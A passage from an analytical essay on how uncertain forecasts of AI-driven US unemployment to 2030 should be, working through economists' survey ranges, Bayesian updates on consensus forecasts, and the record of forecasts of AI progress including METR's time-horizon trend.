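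Unemployment under rapid progress would then be just over 10 percent, which is where Amodei's range begins. If rapid progress meant 15 percent unemployment, the middle of his range, uncertainty about which scenario was coming would account for 78 percent of the variance. So Tom Cunningham's claim that people disagree mostly about AI could be right for those who expect highly capable AI to cause mass unemployment, but wrong for the economists in the survey, who don't expect that.

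Better forecasts of AI would therefore also do little to narrow the economists' range. If they learned for certain that progress would be rapid, their standard deviation for unemployment would rise from 1.9 to 2.5 points. Karger and colleagues found that the pooled spread for output growth is also larger under rapid progress, by a third.

The 2.5 for the rapid scenario is the least reliable number in the table. No economy has been through anything like that scenario, so there is no record of forecast errors to compare it with. Doubling only that number, to 5, raises the overall standard deviation from 1.87 to 2.47, a factor of 1.3. A forecaster who trusts the economists about slow and moderate progress, but thinks they are far too sure about rapid progress, would therefore make a correction close to the smaller of the two historical ones.

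### Could the unemployment rate show who was right?

Suppose AI raises unemployment by half a percentage point over three years. That would put about 840,000 more people out of work, but it is only a quarter of the usual error in three-year unemployment forecasts.

If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, the evidence in any one outcome is easy to calculate. Say unemployment turns out exactly half a point above forecast, just as the half-point effect would predict. That outcome is only slightly more likely with the effect than without it:

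e^(0.5² / (2 × 2²)) ≈ 1.03 times as likely

Someone who gave the effect a 50 percent chance of being real should now give it 50.8 percent. Waiting for more forecasts wouldn't help much. The average of *n* separate errors typically strays by 2/√*n* points, so it would take 64 forecasts for an effect of half a point to be twice that size. At three years per forecast, collecting them would take 192 years.

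For a five-point effect, the same formula gives e^(25/8), or about 23, so the odds against such an effect would rise 23-fold if unemployment came in exactly on forecast. The national rate can therefore count heavily against a forecast of mass unemployment by a given date, but it can neither confirm nor refute a small effect. Unemployment of 4 percent doesn't prove that AI has cost no jobs, nor does a one-point rise prove that it has. The jobs lost to Chinese imports also barely showed up in the national rate.

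### Should the central forecast move?

Past errors are no reason to raise or lower forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, because neither the unemployment forecasts nor the productivity forecasts that Kishor studied were consistently too high or too low.

The starting point matters more. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, only 1.5 points above the lowest monthly rate since 1948 and more than 10 points below the highest. It averaged about 6 percent from 1996 to 2015, so some rise would be normal even without AI. The economists seem to have allowed for this, because their median forecast for 2030 is 5.0 percent even if AI progress is slow. A rise to 5 percent by then would therefore be almost no evidence about AI's effect.

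Their range is also lopsided, reaching 2.8 points above the median but only 2.0 below it. If each half follows a normal curve, the average outcome is higher than the median:

average − median = 0.4 × (2.8 − 2.0) / 1.28 ≈ 0.25

The average is therefore about 5.25 percent. If the range is too narrow by a factor of two, the gap doubles and the average rises to 5.5 percent. Correcting for overconfidence thus adds about a quarter of a point, without requiring any view about AI. A government setting money aside for unemployment benefits should use the average, since a bad outcome costs it more than a good one saves.

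### How much is a calm consensus worth?

The economists in the survey put a 61 percent chance on moderate or rapid AI progress, but their forecasts stay close to trend. They expect output to grow 2.5 percent a year to 2030, compared with 2.4 percent from 2021 to 2025. Karger and colleagues calculate that their forecasts imply a speed-up in total factor productivity by 2030 about half as large as the one computers brought in the late 1990s.

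Forecasters have predicted near-trend outcomes before real turns, such as the computer boom and Britain's productivity slump. They did the same when the alarm was false, as when others expected offshoring to empty American offices. A calm forecast is therefore weak evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how weak. Assume a 20 percent chance that AI will break the old patterns in the labour market. Assume also that forecasters predict a near-trend outcome 90 percent of the time when a break is coming, and 98 percent of the time when it isn't. After hearing a near-trend forecast, the chance of a break is:

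(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.18 / 0.964 ≈ 19 percent

All three inputs are illustrative, but the record on recessions provides measured values. In An and colleagues' data, 11.7 percent of years were recession years. In April of the year before, forecasters predicted no recession for 97 percent of the recession years and for more than 99 percent of the other years. Someone who heard a forecast of no recession should therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance of a recession from 11.7 to 11.4 percent.

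Forecasters tend to be wrong together, so the evidence from a panel of 69 economists is much closer to that from a single forecaster. If the economists were independent and each had the reliability assumed above, their agreement would cut the 20 percent to less than a tenth of a percent.

A better objection is that these economists were thinking specifically about AI, while forecasters before a recession usually have no particular danger in mind. That should make a near-trend forecast from them more informative. If forecasters who study a specific danger still miss 60 percent of breaks, and predict a near-trend outcome 95 percent of the time when no break is coming, their near-trend forecast lowers the chance of a break from 20 to 14 percent. Those assumptions seem generous to them, since economists in the early 1990s did study trade with poor countries and still underestimated its effect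 on some towns.

A consensus warning of a break would be much more informative than a forecast of no break. Under the original assumptions, a warning would raise the chance of a break from 20 to 56 percent. In the recession data, 5 of the forecasters' 13 warnings were right, or 38 percent.

In most of these cases, the result stays close to the initial 20 percent. That initial figure has to come from evidence about AI itself and about whether AI resembles the shocks that produced the forecasting record.

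### Is AI like the shocks in the record?

The largest errors in unemployment forecasts came from recessions, which are sudden, whereas the mix of occupations has recently shifted by only about 1 percent of jobs a year. If AI changes that mix at a similar pace, its effect should be easier to anticipate than a financial crisis, which is a reason for narrower forecast ranges.

How much narrower depends on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. When the flow is steady, the share of workers who are unemployed because of AI is the share it displaces each year multiplied by how long they take to find work. Suppose AI tripled the pace of occupational change, displacing an extra 2.1 percent of workers a year:

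| Time to find a new job | Added to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| Six months | about 1 point |
| One year | about 2 points |
| Two years | about 4 points |

The tripling and the durations are assumptions, but they illustrate why slow occupational change is only partly reassuring. Unemployment can still rise a lot if displaced workers take long enough to find new jobs. If many of them stop looking, as in the towns that competed with China, labor force participation falls instead.

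Even if change is slow, the total range can't be narrower than it would be without AI. A recession before 2030 is possible whatever happens with AI, and the ordinary error of 2 points already includes that risk.

#### How good were past forecasts of AI?

Unlike unemployment forecasts, forecasts of what AI would be able to do have tended to err in one direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various subjects answered questions about threats to humanity, including some about AI. Three years later, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had given to what happened in AI.

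| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An expert who gave 25 percent to what happened may have done reasonably well, depending on how many other outcomes were possible. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent is hard to defend however many there were. But all four results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one forecasting error than to four independent ones.

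An earlier set of contests, run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, had similar results. AI experts and superforecasters both predicted too little progress on tests such as MATH, and actual scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

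Forecasters have overestimated progress in some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

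Metaculus forecasters expect larger job losses than official forecasters do, and as a crowd they did well in Steinhardt's contests, but that success may not make their job forecasts more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views about risks by 2100. Those risks were catastrophes, so the finding may not apply to jobs, but it is a reason not to choose between the two groups by their short-run scores.

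Forecasters have consistently underestimated AI progress, which justifies raising the probability of rapid progress. But doubling it from 14 to 28 percent raises the economists' average forecast of unemployment in 2030 by only 0.14 percentage points, because they expect rapid progress to add just one point. Their forecast of labor force participation in 2050 falls by about 0.4 points. Underestimating AI progress therefore has little effect on job forecasts unless economists are also wrong about the effects of capable AI.

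#### Progress is speeding up

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. At that rate it would pass 40 hours, a working week, within about two months. The survey's moderate scenario has AI doing almost all five-day freelance software jobs by the end of 2030. That is a stricter test than succeeding half the time, but the trend is running years ahead of the scenario.

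METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is, and METR's staff thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

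An outside check supports METR's trend in time horizons more than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 20-hour horizon might really be 9 hours or 46. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR tested on harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to rule out.

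Fast and accelerating progress in AI is a reason for wider forecast ranges, because the economy could change before 2030 in ways that past data don't capture. Lee argues that the link between an occupation's exposure to AI and what happens to its jobs will probably change as AI improves, so an estimate of that link from the past few years may no longer hold.

#### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics answer that a model's test results are a poor guide to what employers will do with it, partly because of what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. In most jobs, computers can't check answers that way. METR's November tests included work that needs judgement, and the models did worse at it. When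 asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's researchers found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI also performs worse on real work than the benchmark trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google with lengths projected from benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that its agents completed about 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

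At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is about five doublings, or 18 months. If the gap stays the same size, performance on real work trails the benchmarks by a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, which would mean the delay is growing. OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly at real work. In March they completed only 23 percent of the same class of tasks.

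The sceptics' other argument, about employers, is stronger. Lee lists obstacles to using a capable system, including the cost of complementary investments, access to data, rules about who may use it, and whether managers and workers accept it. Firms also tend to adopt AI first where they expect the largest gains, so early successes may overstate what later adopters will get. The economists in the survey expect slow adoption even if the technology advances rapidly. Their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, or 24 percent if progress is rapid.

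If the sceptics are right, the most likely effect on jobs by 2030 is small. Their argument does less to justify a narrow range, because a delay of unknown length is itself a source of uncertainty. Assume that AI will eventually raise unemployment by 4 points, and that the only question is whether this happens before 2030. Using the *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² formula and the ordinary error of 2 points gives:

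| Chance that it happens before 2030 | Added to the average forecast | Standard deviation | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.4 points | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.0 point | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A sceptic who sees only a 10 percent chance of such an effect by 2030 should widen the range by about 17 percent and raise the average by 0.4 points. Keeping the ordinary range makes sense only if the sceptic is almost certain that employers will be slow, and economists have seldom predicted the timing of changes reliably.
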